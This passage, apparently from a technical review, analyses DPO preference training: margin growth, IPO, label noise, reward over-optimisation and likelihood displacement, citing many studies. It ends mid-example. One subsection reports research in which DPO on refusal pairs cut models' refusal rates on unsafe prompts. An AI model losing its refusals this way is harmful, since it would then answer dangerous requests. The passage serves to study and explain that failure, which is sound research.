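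For comparison, the formula for the optimal policy gives the accuracy that perfect training on those pairs would produce. This accuracy depends on β, and its median over the tested values was between 93% and 99% without length normalisation.

The size of this shortfall is only a rough guide. A unanimous verdict makes the formula's ratio infinite, so Chen and colleagues replace a share of 1 with a number slightly below 1, and the ideal figure depends partly on that choice. The shortfall also includes any failure to generalise, because it is measured on validation pairs.

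One study trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, using three random seeds for each model, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell and margins grew, mostly on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order. The pairs hardest to correct were also substantially longer.

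The training runs used a single dataset, and the models in both experiments are all small and date from early 2024 or before, so the percentages are historical results for the method. The threshold follows from arithmetic, so it applies to a model of any size.

### The argument that DPO and RLHF part ways

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* builds a stronger claim on the same observation. It argues that DPO optimises advantage over the reference policy instead of agreement with human preferences, and that it can converge while still favouring rejected responses. Written out, the condition for equivalence mentioned earlier is that every pair in the dataset satisfies

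log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β,

which is the same as requiring π* to rank every pair correctly. When a pair violates this, the paper defines an "undesirable solution space" of policies whose log-odds gap is negative but higher than the reference's. The policy with a margin of 0.4 in the example above falls in this region.

The paper first proves that π* doesn't minimise the DPO loss when the condition fails, because shifting a little probability from the rejected response to the chosen one lowers the loss on that pair. It also predicts that training will stall before the chosen response becomes more likely than the rejected one, because each pair's update is weighted by σ(−margin), which shrinks as the margin grows.

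The proof of non-equivalence doesn't show that the condition is responsible for the result. If the data contain only the label "chosen beats rejected", the same shift lowers the loss on every pair, including those that satisfy the condition. For example, raising a margin from 1 to 1.2 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.26 whatever the reference's ranking was. If the data contain both verdicts in Bradley-Terry proportions, π* remains the minimiser even when the condition fails, as in the earlier case of A and C at β = 5. The paper's proof of equivalence relies on Bradley-Terry proportions, while its proof of non-equivalence counts only one verdict, so the results differ because of the labels, not the reference's ranking.

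Two passages in the paper's own appendices also weaken the claim. According to the first, the substitution central to DPO's derivation is valid whichever response π* favours. According to the second, RLHF would also rank the rejected response above the chosen one, and this is the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. A policy in the "undesirable" region may therefore be optimal under both methods.

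The argument about training speed is stronger, but it describes slow progress rather than convergence. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however badly the reference ranks it. In the 100-to-1 example, the weight is still 0.39 when the chosen response becomes as likely as the rejected one. With a reference gap of −47, the weight would have fallen to about 0.009 by that point, so such a pair could easily still be in the wrong order when training stops.

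Gaps of that size are common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of the UltraFeedback dataset, the paper reports a standard deviation of 46.7 in the reference gap and finds that 45.5% of pairs violate its condition at β = 0.1. But the average reward difference divided by β is only 0.20, so the average reward difference is 0.02, which implies that annotators prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time. That is implausibly close to indifference, and the rewards may be on a different scale from the Bradley-Terry model's. The violation rate is not very sensitive to this, because it mostly reflects how often the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. If the gaps are treated as normally distributed, roughly 37% of pairs would still violate the condition with a reward difference of 1 on every pair.

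### The proposed constraint and its results

The paper's remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds γ times the average log-odds gap on the dataset's pairs to J. In the loss, this becomes a handicap that the margin has to overcome:

L_CPO = −E[log σ(margin − γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

The paper proves that, with γ large enough, the optimal policy ranks every pair in the dataset correctly. Ranking every pair correctly is a different goal from maximising J, since it puts the chosen response ahead even when barely half of people prefer it. Another variant imposes a minimum gap on each pair as a hard constraint, but the paper doesn't test it.

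The handicap is hard to apply as written to long responses. If a 200-token response has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, 1/π_ref is 10⁶⁰, which overflows ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The experiments use γ = 0.25, so they presumably rescale the probabilities. The paper's bound on its approximation error also requires γ to be below about 0.02 when β is 0.1, even if the reference probabilities are close to 1.

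On clean data, CPO's gains are modest. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers with a baseline's and corrects the score for length. CPO's win rate there was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO, a variant without a reference policy. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, CPO scored 32.6%, DPO 28.9% and SimPO 30.0%. CPO's 90% confidence interval on Arena-Hard overlaps with SimPO's and is just above DPO's.

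The paper also deliberately damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO then scored 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2, while CPO scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. These large differences support the view that DPO inherits the faults of a poor reference. They don't show how far DPO's score fell, because the paper had switched to a newer judge and doesn't report that judge's score for DPO with an undamaged reference.

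If negative reference gaps were the main problem, replacing them with zero in the DPO loss should recover most of CPO's gain, but that version scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. The paper presents this as evidence for its adaptive handicap, but the result also suggests that much of CPO's gain comes from something other than correcting the negative gaps.

### What the margin leaves out

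Multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 could mean that the chosen response has become 22,000 times more likely while the rejected one has not changed, or that the chosen response has become 100 times less likely and the rejected one 2.2 million times less likely. According to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely. The separate log-probabilities distinguish these cases, so they are worth plotting next to the margin.

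The margin also covers only responses in the dataset, and the policy may generate different ones. Chen and colleagues tested how well performance on the pairs tracks the quality of generated text by sampling 500 responses from Pythia 2.8B at points during DPO training, with GPT-4 as the judge. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out pairs kept improving, so a developer watching only the loss and the margin would have missed the decline. They saw the same pattern when they varied the strength of the reference term in the loss.

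A larger margin on one prompt than on another indicates a more confident prediction about which response wins, but not a better answer. In the earlier examples, D beats E by 2 and A beats B by 1, although A is a better response than D. The average chosen reward in a training log still contains the offsets that make implicit rewards incomparable across prompts, so two datasets can give different averages even if their chosen responses are equally good.

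## Why the margin keeps growing during training

DPO training can push a margin far past the size that the labels justify, and the gradient of the loss shows why. If m is the margin of a pair, the loss is −log σ(m), and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

−β σ(−m) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

A training step moves against this gradient, which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The bracket sets the direction of each pair's update, and σ(−m) sets its weight. Under the implicit reward, σ(−m) is the probability that the rejected response is preferred, so the pairs that the model gets most wrong receive the most weight.

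| Margin | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |

The weight on a pair's gradient shrinks quickly as its margin grows, but it never reaches zero or changes sign. Taken alone, a pair therefore pushes its own margin up at every step, however large the margin already is.

The shrinking weight can slow learning considerably. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions. With a frozen reference, DPO's ranking accuracy peaked at 50%. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets every margin to zero and every weight to 0.5. Doing this every 2,000 steps raised the peak to 68%, and every 200 steps to 73%. The drawback is that nothing then ties the policy to the model it started from.

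### A single label has no finite optimum

Suppose a pair appears in the dataset once, with one preference label. Its loss falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite margin minimises it.

Changing β doesn't stop the margin from growing, because a larger margin gives a lower loss at any β. To reach a margin of 5, the log-odds gap has to change by 50 if β is 0.1 and by 5 if β is 1. The chosen response's probability can't exceed 1, so an infinite margin requires the rejected response's probability to fall to zero.

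This is how the KL penalty loses its force. When the reward difference is finite, the penalty has something to balance. Xu and colleagues work out the case of two responses with known rewards, where training increases J directly. The log-odds gap then changes at a rate proportional to

(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) − margin,

so it stops moving when the margin equals the reward difference. The penalty works like a spring here, and a larger β makes it stiffer. With a single label, however, the observed preference is 100%, and the Bradley-Terry reward difference that fits it best is infinite. No finite β can balance an infinite reward, and the formula for π* gives the rejected response zero probability at every β. This happens even if only 73% of people would have given that verdict.

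An explicit reward model is trained with the same loss, so its best-fitting scores are infinite too. But developers stop training it while the scores are still finite, and the second stage of RLHF then applies β to those scores. In DPO, the policy's final distance from the reference depends on when training stops as well as on β.

The margin can be infinite even when the policy is still close to the reference model. If a rejected response starts with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, setting that probability to zero and rescaling the rest adds only about 10⁻⁶⁰ to the reverse KL. But a neural network can't make such an isolated change, because it uses the same parameters for all responses. An update that lowers the probability of one response will change the probabilities of many others.

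### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in 2023. It replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

L_IPO = (change in the log-odds gap − 1/(2τ))².

The change is measured from the reference policy, and τ has the same role as β in DPO. With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5, which multiplies the chosen response's odds against the rejected one by about 148. If the gap exceeds the target, the loss rises and the gradient pushes the gap back down. So τ determines a pair's final gap, even if the pair has only one label.

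IPO's target margin falls linearly as labels disagree more. If a fraction ε of the labels for a pair favour the other response, the average loss is lowest at a margin of (1 − 2ε)/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, that is 5 when the labels are unanimous, 4 when 10% disagree and 0 when they are evenly split. DPO's optimal margin instead follows the log-odds of the labels, which become infinite as disagreement disappears. IPO's target stays finite, but the logistic function no longer converts its margin into a preference probability.

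### How fast the margin grows in theory

To follow the margin over time, Xu and colleagues simplify the problem to one prompt with two possible responses. They also assume gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small. The DPO loss then raises one response's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount, which leaves a single equation. In terms of the margin, with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time, it is

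dm/dt = β² σ(−m).

If the margin starts at zero, the solution satisfies

eᵐ + m = 1 + β²t.

For large t, the exponential dominates and m is approximately log(β²t). The margin has no upper limit, but its growth becomes very slow. It reaches 1 when β²t is about 2.7, 5 when β²t is about 152, and 10 when β²t is about 22,000. Each unit takes roughly 2.7 times as long as the one before.

Under the same assumptions, IPO's gap instead converges exponentially to its target, with its distance from the target shrinking in proportion to exp(−2τ²t).

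### Growth in trained models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Qwen3-8B, using 500 maths problems with a correct and an incorrect solution for each. They set β and τ to 0.1 and trained a small set of added weights (LoRA). Their "margin" is the log-odds gap without β, so multiplying their DPO figures by 0.1 gives the margins used here, apart from any gap the reference policy already had.

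By step 2,000, DPO's gap had reached 1,540, which corresponds to a margin of about 154. IPO's gap fluctuated around its predicted value of 5. In six other models from five families, DPO's gap ended between 204 and 629, and IPO's between 0.5 and 7.2.

The contrast between the two losses is clear, but the individual DPO numbers are unreliable. Four runs that differed only in random seed had gaps of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps. The evidence that growth is logarithmic is also limited. The predicted curve accounts for 85% of the variance in the main run. When Xu and colleagues trained with 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line in two cases and worse in the third. Each of those runs had only six measurements.

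The one-pair equation can't explain a margin of 154 either. The weight at that margin is about 10⁻⁶⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so training on the pair itself no longer changes its margin. Any further growth must come mostly from updates on other pairs, which still have large weights and share the same parameters. Xu and colleagues derive an equation for this effect and conclude that the hardest pairs come to dominate training. Updates on those pairs can also reduce an easy pair's margin. In a longer run on 11,600 maths examples, 4 of 50 tracked pairs reached a gap above 100 under standard DPO and then fell back below 100.

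The growth rate also depends on the optimiser. These runs used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so partly offsets the shrinking weight. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that DPO's margin has no limit and IPO's does, and don't predict how fast the margin grows per training step.

### Disagreement among annotators sets a limit

The picture changes if the data contain both verdicts. Suppose that a share ε of labels favour the response that the majority rejects. The majority labels push the margin up with weight σ(−m), and the minority labels push it down with weight σ(m). The average push is

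(1 − ε)σ(−m) − εσ(m) = σ(−m) − ε.

So the margin stops growing when the weight has fallen to ε, which happens at

m = log((1 − ε)/ε).

On average, training raises the margin when it is below this value and lowers it when it is above, so the margin settles there. Xu and colleagues call ε "label noise" and describe the change from unlimited to limited growth as a phase transition.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this limit is the correct margin from the previous section, the true reward difference when a share ε of people disagree with the majority. If the minority labels reflect real differences of opinion, calling them noise is misleading, because the reward can't be identified without them. The limit is too low if they are mistakes by annotators who would otherwise all agree.

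The experiments with deliberately flipped labels follow the predicted order but miss the predicted size:

| Share of labels flipped | Measured gap | Measured margin | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,041 | 104 | no limit |
| 5% | 114 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 97 | 9.7 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 64 | 6.4 | 1.4 |

The measured margins are about four times as large as the theory predicts. To account for this, Xu and colleagues replace β with an effective value of β/4.4, fitted to the run without flipped labels. The theory then predicts gaps of 130, 97 and 61, close to those measured. The flipped labels limited the margin but did not make it a calibrated prediction, because a margin of 9.7 still implies that about 1 person in 16,000 would disagree, when 1 label in 10 did.

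One reason for the discrepancy may be that the theory averages over labels as if every pair had received both. If each pair has one label, flipping 10% of the labels leaves 90% of the pairs with only the right label and 10% with only the wrong one. Each pair's loss still approaches its minimum only as the margin grows to infinity in the direction of its label. The limit applies only to the extent that the network treats similar pairs alike, so a network that memorises individual labels can exceed it. Xu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to interactions between pairs with shared parameters. Their fitted factor also changes with the data, from 1/4.4 on 500 examples to 1/1.9 on the full dataset. The theory comes from a preprint and is best treated as a guide to the shape of the curves.

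### Repeated and smoothed labels

Collecting several labels per pair limits the margin when annotators disagree, because the pair's loss is then minimised at a finite margin. If the annotators all agree, the margin can still grow without limit. On a pair where 90% of people prefer the same response, ten annotators will be unanimous about a third of the time.

Label smoothing sets a limit without extra annotation. It treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong:

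L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

With ε = 0.05, raising a pair's margin above 2.9 does not lower its loss. A single ε is cruder than repeated labels because it assumes the same level of disagreement on every pair. Soft labels give each pair its own estimated preference probability, so they are more precise if the estimates are good.

Smoothing has had mixed results. Xu and colleagues compared methods on IFEval, a benchmark that checks objectively whether a response follows its instructions. cDPO, the smoothed version of DPO, scored 64.1%, 59.8% and 70.6% on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, while ordinary DPO scored 65.1%, 60.6% and 71.9%. Smoothing SimPO, the variant without a reference policy, raised its scores by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points, though the 0.3-point gain is within the variation between seeds.

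Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.2 in smoothed SimPO cut the final gap from 1,605 to 341, but accuracy on preference pairs stayed between 49% and 52% throughout, about the same as guessing.

### When a growing margin carries over to new pairs

A model can have positive margins on its training pairs and still fail on others. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, prove conditions under which the margins carry over. Their theory covers one-token responses, such as "Yes" and "No", and gradient flow on the model's last linear layer. The margin of pair j then grows at a rate proportional to

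(β²/N) Σᵢ σ(−mᵢ) × sᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ,

where N is the number of training pairs. The factor cᵢⱼ is the inner product of the two prompts' hidden representations, which measures their similarity. The factor sᵢⱼ compares the responses. It is 2 if both pairs prefer the same token over the same alternative, 0 if they have no tokens in common, and −2 if their preferences are reversed. Each training pair thus pushes on other pairs as well as itself, and the same formula gives the margin of a pair that isn't in the training set.

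To get a guarantee, Im and Li assume that the data cover K concepts, such as being risk-averse. Each concept has two Gaussian clusters of prompts, one for statements that fit it and one for statements that oppose it. Different concepts vary in perpendicular directions. All prompts in a cluster have the same preferred and rejected tokens, and the dataset contains Q prompts from each cluster. The clusters must be narrow, with a standard deviation of at most 1/(4√Q), and the concepts can't share answer tokens too often.

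Under these assumptions, every training margin is positive with high probability after a finite time proportional to K/β². At that point the margins lie between about 0.03 and 1.1. The share of new pairs from the same distribution with a margin of zero or less is then at most

2KQ² exp(−Q^(1/4)/6).

This bound is uninformative at realistic sizes. Even with one concept, it falls below 100% only once Q reaches about 5.6 billion. Im and Li provide a tighter version in an appendix. The guarantee also covers only the early part of training. It doesn't extend to margins above 1.1, and a margin of 1.1 still has a weight of 0.25.

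The dependence on K is easier to test. Im and Li fine-tuned all of Llama 2's parameters on between 1 and 16 personas from an Anthropic dataset, in which the model judges whether it would make a given statement. Margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training and test statements. This supports the predicted trend but not the bound, because the theorem requires different concepts to have different sets of answers, and every persona has the same two. Im and Li also measure generalisation only by the sign of the margin on new pairs, not by the quality of the text the model generates.

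### Whether a larger margin means better responses

In Chen and colleagues' runs, win rates fell while performance on the pairs improved. Similar declines occur with explicit reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second, proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, then trained a policy to maximise the proxy's score. Because the proxy is imperfect, pushing its score too high can lower the gold score.

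In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in methods without a separate reward model. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which were small even for 2024. All three methods consistently led to over-optimisation, meaning that past a certain point, moving further from the reference made the model worse. The pattern was often clearest in the smaller models.

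Unlimited margin growth can't fully explain the limits of offline preference optimisation, because IPO has a finite target margin. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which has zero gradient once a pair's margin passes a threshold. Limiting the margins of the labelled pairs doesn't limit how much the policy changes elsewhere.

Limiting the margin can help. In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a hinge loss with target margins from 0 to 1. Their margin is the difference in average log-probability per token, without a reference policy, so its values aren't comparable with DPO's. As they raised the target, the average margin kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. With a target of 0.4, more than half the pairs had passed the target late in training and no longer contributed to the updates. They also applied the cutoff to DPO's own margin, which raised the length-controlled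 win rate from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama 3 8B and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma 2 9B.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to the way offline losses approximate the KL penalty. For small margins, the DPO loss on a pair is roughly

0.69 − m/2 + m²/8.

The squared term in the approximate loss restrains the policy. If the current policy generated the pairs, the term's average gradient would be proportional to the gradient of the reverse KL. When the pairs come from the reference policy instead, this holds only while the two policies are close. In a toy problem with four possible responses, Nguyen and colleagues found that the two gradients nearly agreed when β was large but could point in opposing directions when β was small. The approximation also fails as margins grow. It reaches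 its minimum at a margin of 2, while the exact loss keeps falling.

Their experiments used Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts, with a gold reward model as annotator and judge. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the existing remedies they tried reached their best win rate after 30–40% of the training data. Performance then declined as the KL divergence kept rising.

Their own remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by

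(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) × (π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)),

with a cap to prevent a few pairs from dominating. Without the cap, and if both policies can produce the same responses, this reweighting gives an unbiased estimate of the DPO loss on the policy's own samples. IS-DPO's win rate didn't decline at β = 0.01, and its KL divergence stayed much lower, levelling off at about 30.

The gains were smaller in ordinary training on dialogue and instruction data, with β = 0.05 and a single pass through the data:

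| Test | DPO | IS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless, win rate with a reward model as judge | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| Helpful and Harmless, win rate with GPT-4o mini as judge | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 5.39 | 5.44 |

The first two rows are averages over three seeds, and their differences are several times the standard deviation between seeds. The last two rows are too close to support a firm conclusion without a similar measure of variation.

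IS-DPO seems to work largely as a form of early stopping. The average ratio π/π_ref on the dataset's responses fell during training, so the importance weights shrank and the pairs contributed less and less to the loss. The falling ratio also means that the policy was making these responses less likely and moving probability to responses that nobody had labelled.

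## Where the probability goes when the chosen response also becomes less likely

The margin can grow while both responses in a pair become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so the probability the pair loses must go to other responses.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

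When answers are one token long, the probability they lose can be most of the total. A long response has almost no probability to lose, so the drop matters mainly because the same update also changes many similar responses, which together can account for much of the total probability.

Some fall in the chosen response's probability is expected. In the earlier three-response example, the exact optimum halves A's probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that the fall is inevitable. If the chosen responses are fresh samples from the reference policy, the average of log(π/π_ref) over them is minus the forward KL, which can't be positive. Song and colleagues object that developers more often sample both responses from the reference and then label them. The argument then applies to the average over both responses, so the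 chosen ones can rise on average only if the rejected ones fall by at least as much.

### Coupled gradients

A training step changes both responses through the same parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the consequences. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

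chosen: ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l

rejected: g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖².

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. To first order, a DPO gradient step on this pair changes the gap between the two log-probabilities in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖², so the gap grows unless the gradients are equal. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². Yuan and colleagues call this coupling of the two gradients "gradient entanglement".

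For example, suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8. Their inner product is 1.6, so the chosen log-probability changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4, in the same units. With these lengths, the chosen response would become more likely at any cosine below 0.5. If the chosen gradient is longer, both responses can become more likely, which is a problem when the rejected response is unsafe.

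Yuan and colleagues often found that the gradient of the log-probability had a larger norm for the rejected response than for the chosen one, which is consistent with both log-probabilities usually falling. When they trained Mistral 7B on the Reddit summarisation data, DPO lowered both.

### Text that both responses share

One reason the two gradients can point the same way is that the chosen and rejected responses share text. Yuan and colleagues credit Pal and colleagues (*Smaug*, 2024) with observing that DPO lowers the chosen response's probability when the two responses differ by only a few tokens.

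Suppose two responses differ only in a single token in the middle. The text before that token is identical, so the loss's upward and downward effects on its probability cancel. At the differing token, the loss raises the probability of the chosen version and lowers that of the rejected one, as intended. The later tokens are the problem, because the loss raises the probability of each one in the chosen response and lowers the probability of the same token in the rejected response.

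These pushes aren't equal, because a token's gradient is larger when the model gives the token a lower probability. If a shared token has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.8 in the rejected one, the upward push on its score is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.2. A network that treats the two contexts as nearly the same will therefore make the token less likely in both. Each further shared token adds to the fall. This reasoning relies on the assumption in *Smaug* that shared tokens are more likely after the chosen text than after the rejected text.

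Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 small to prefer the correct sentiment label for a tweet. When the answers were "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen answer became more likely. It became less likely when both answers continued with "sentiment", and its probability fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". However, the measured gradients in the longer cases didn't cross the threshold at which the chosen answer should become less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation is too loose. The experiment is stronger evidence for the role of shared text than for the exact condition.

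### Similar internal representations

Shared text can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues found large falls in the chosen response's probability even with one-token answers. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives averages over ten prompts, using the chosen token's lowest probability during training.

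| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |

The shift in the last row is benign, though it looks the most dramatic, because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". The harmful shifts occurred when the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings.

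Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it produce "Yes" because of how its last layer scores tokens. Each token's score is the inner product of its own vector and a vector representing the text so far. To separate "No" from "Never", a gradient step moves the text vector along the difference between their token vectors. The subtraction removes much of what the two share, probably including whatever encodes negation, so the remaining direction may point towards quite different words, such as "Yes".

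In an invented example with two coordinates, the first standing for negation, let No be (1, 1), Never (2, 0) and Yes (−1, 1). No minus Never is (−1, 1). Adding this to the text vector raises the score of Yes by 2, leaves No unchanged and lowers Never by 2.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.46 |

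The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 17:1 to about 126:1, so the loss falls, but the model now answers "Yes" nearly half the time.

Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO makes a one-token chosen answer more likely when training changes only the last layer and the text vectors stay fixed. Their proof need not contradict these results, because Razin and colleagues' analysis lets both change.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the text vectors at every position. Writing H_w and H_l for the two sums, they define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

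CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A high CHES score predicts a large fall in the chosen response's probability. Its formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with summed text vectors in place of gradients. Pairs with long rejected responses tend to score high. For Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback data, over 99% of the inner products between text vectors are positive, so each extra rejected token usually raises the score. The underlying theorem gives each inner product its own coefficient, but CHES simplifies this by setting them all to one.

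The score nevertheless worked well in tests. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took 512 pairs at each of five levels, and trained on each set separately. For every model, the changes in chosen log-probability followed exactly the predicted order, from a rise in the lowest-scoring set to the largest fall in the highest-scoring set. Edit distance, the measure that *Smaug* points to, didn't predict the falls. This suggests that token overlap doesn't account for most of the problem in ordinary preference data. It doesn't refute the shared-text mechanism, because few UltraFeedback pairs are likely to be near-identical.

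### The loss of refusals

The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests that a model should refuse, and sampled two responses to each from the model to be trained. They used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not, and preferred refusals. When both or neither were refusals, they used a separate reward model to choose between them.

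| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. No pair in the data ranked compliance above refusal. The models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on such a pair is like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", and probability moved from refusals to harmful answers.

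Razin and colleagues saw the same drop when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. DPO on a different dataset, with human-labelled responses from several models, didn't lower refusal rates. The result comes from two small 2024 models and a training set with a single narrow purpose, but it shows that displacement can occur even when models train on responses they wrote themselves.

### Squeezing towards the most likely tokens

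*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains why probability often gathers on whatever the model already finds most likely. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely of these gets the largest increase, so when the scores are converted to probabilities, less likely tokens can lose probability even though their scores have risen.

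The effect depends heavily on which token the step penalises. The table shows one step of size 1 on four tokens.

| Token | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Penalising D, which had a probability of only 1%, raises A's probability by ten percentage points and lowers every other token's probability. Penalising A spreads its probability over the other tokens. Rejected responses from another model often contain low-probability tokens like D, so Ren and Sutherland expect more squeezing with off-policy data.

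In a DPO pair, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this side effect if the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text. After the responses diverge, the pushes apply to different predictions and need not cancel.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data or from UltraFeedback. They also tracked responses outside the pairs, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones, and all of these became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen response and added up the log-probabilities. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, which shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated. It doesn't show that one particular response gained the probability, because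 the selected tokens don't necessarily form a text that the model would write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) analyses squeezing in models that take images as well as text, and links it to rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature.

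Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, reproduce displacement in a toy network with 4 prompts and 10 responses, two of which never appear in the data. The chosen responses became more likely at first, then less likely as probability moved to the two unseen responses. The paper's explanation is less convincing than the experiment. Yan and colleagues point out that the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In terms of log-probabilities, however, both responses receive the same weight, βσ(−margin), which shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

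In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two loudspeaker settings in a strict format. With a low β, DPO led to malformed outputs. The loss can penalise only the malformed outputs in the dataset, so it doesn't prevent other kinds from gaining probability.

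### When a better unseen response gains

Displacement can also improve a policy. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often raised scores on instruction-following benchmarks, which suggests that many falls in the chosen response's probability are harmless. Song and colleagues give an example in which the fall is desirable.

A policy scores three responses using two features, with y₁ = [1, 0], y₂ = [½, ½] and y₃ = [0, 1]. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The true reward is the first feature plus 10 times the second, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The July 2024 version of the paper swaps these weights, which would make y₁ the best response and contradict the paper's conclusion.) The dataset compares only y₁ and y₂.

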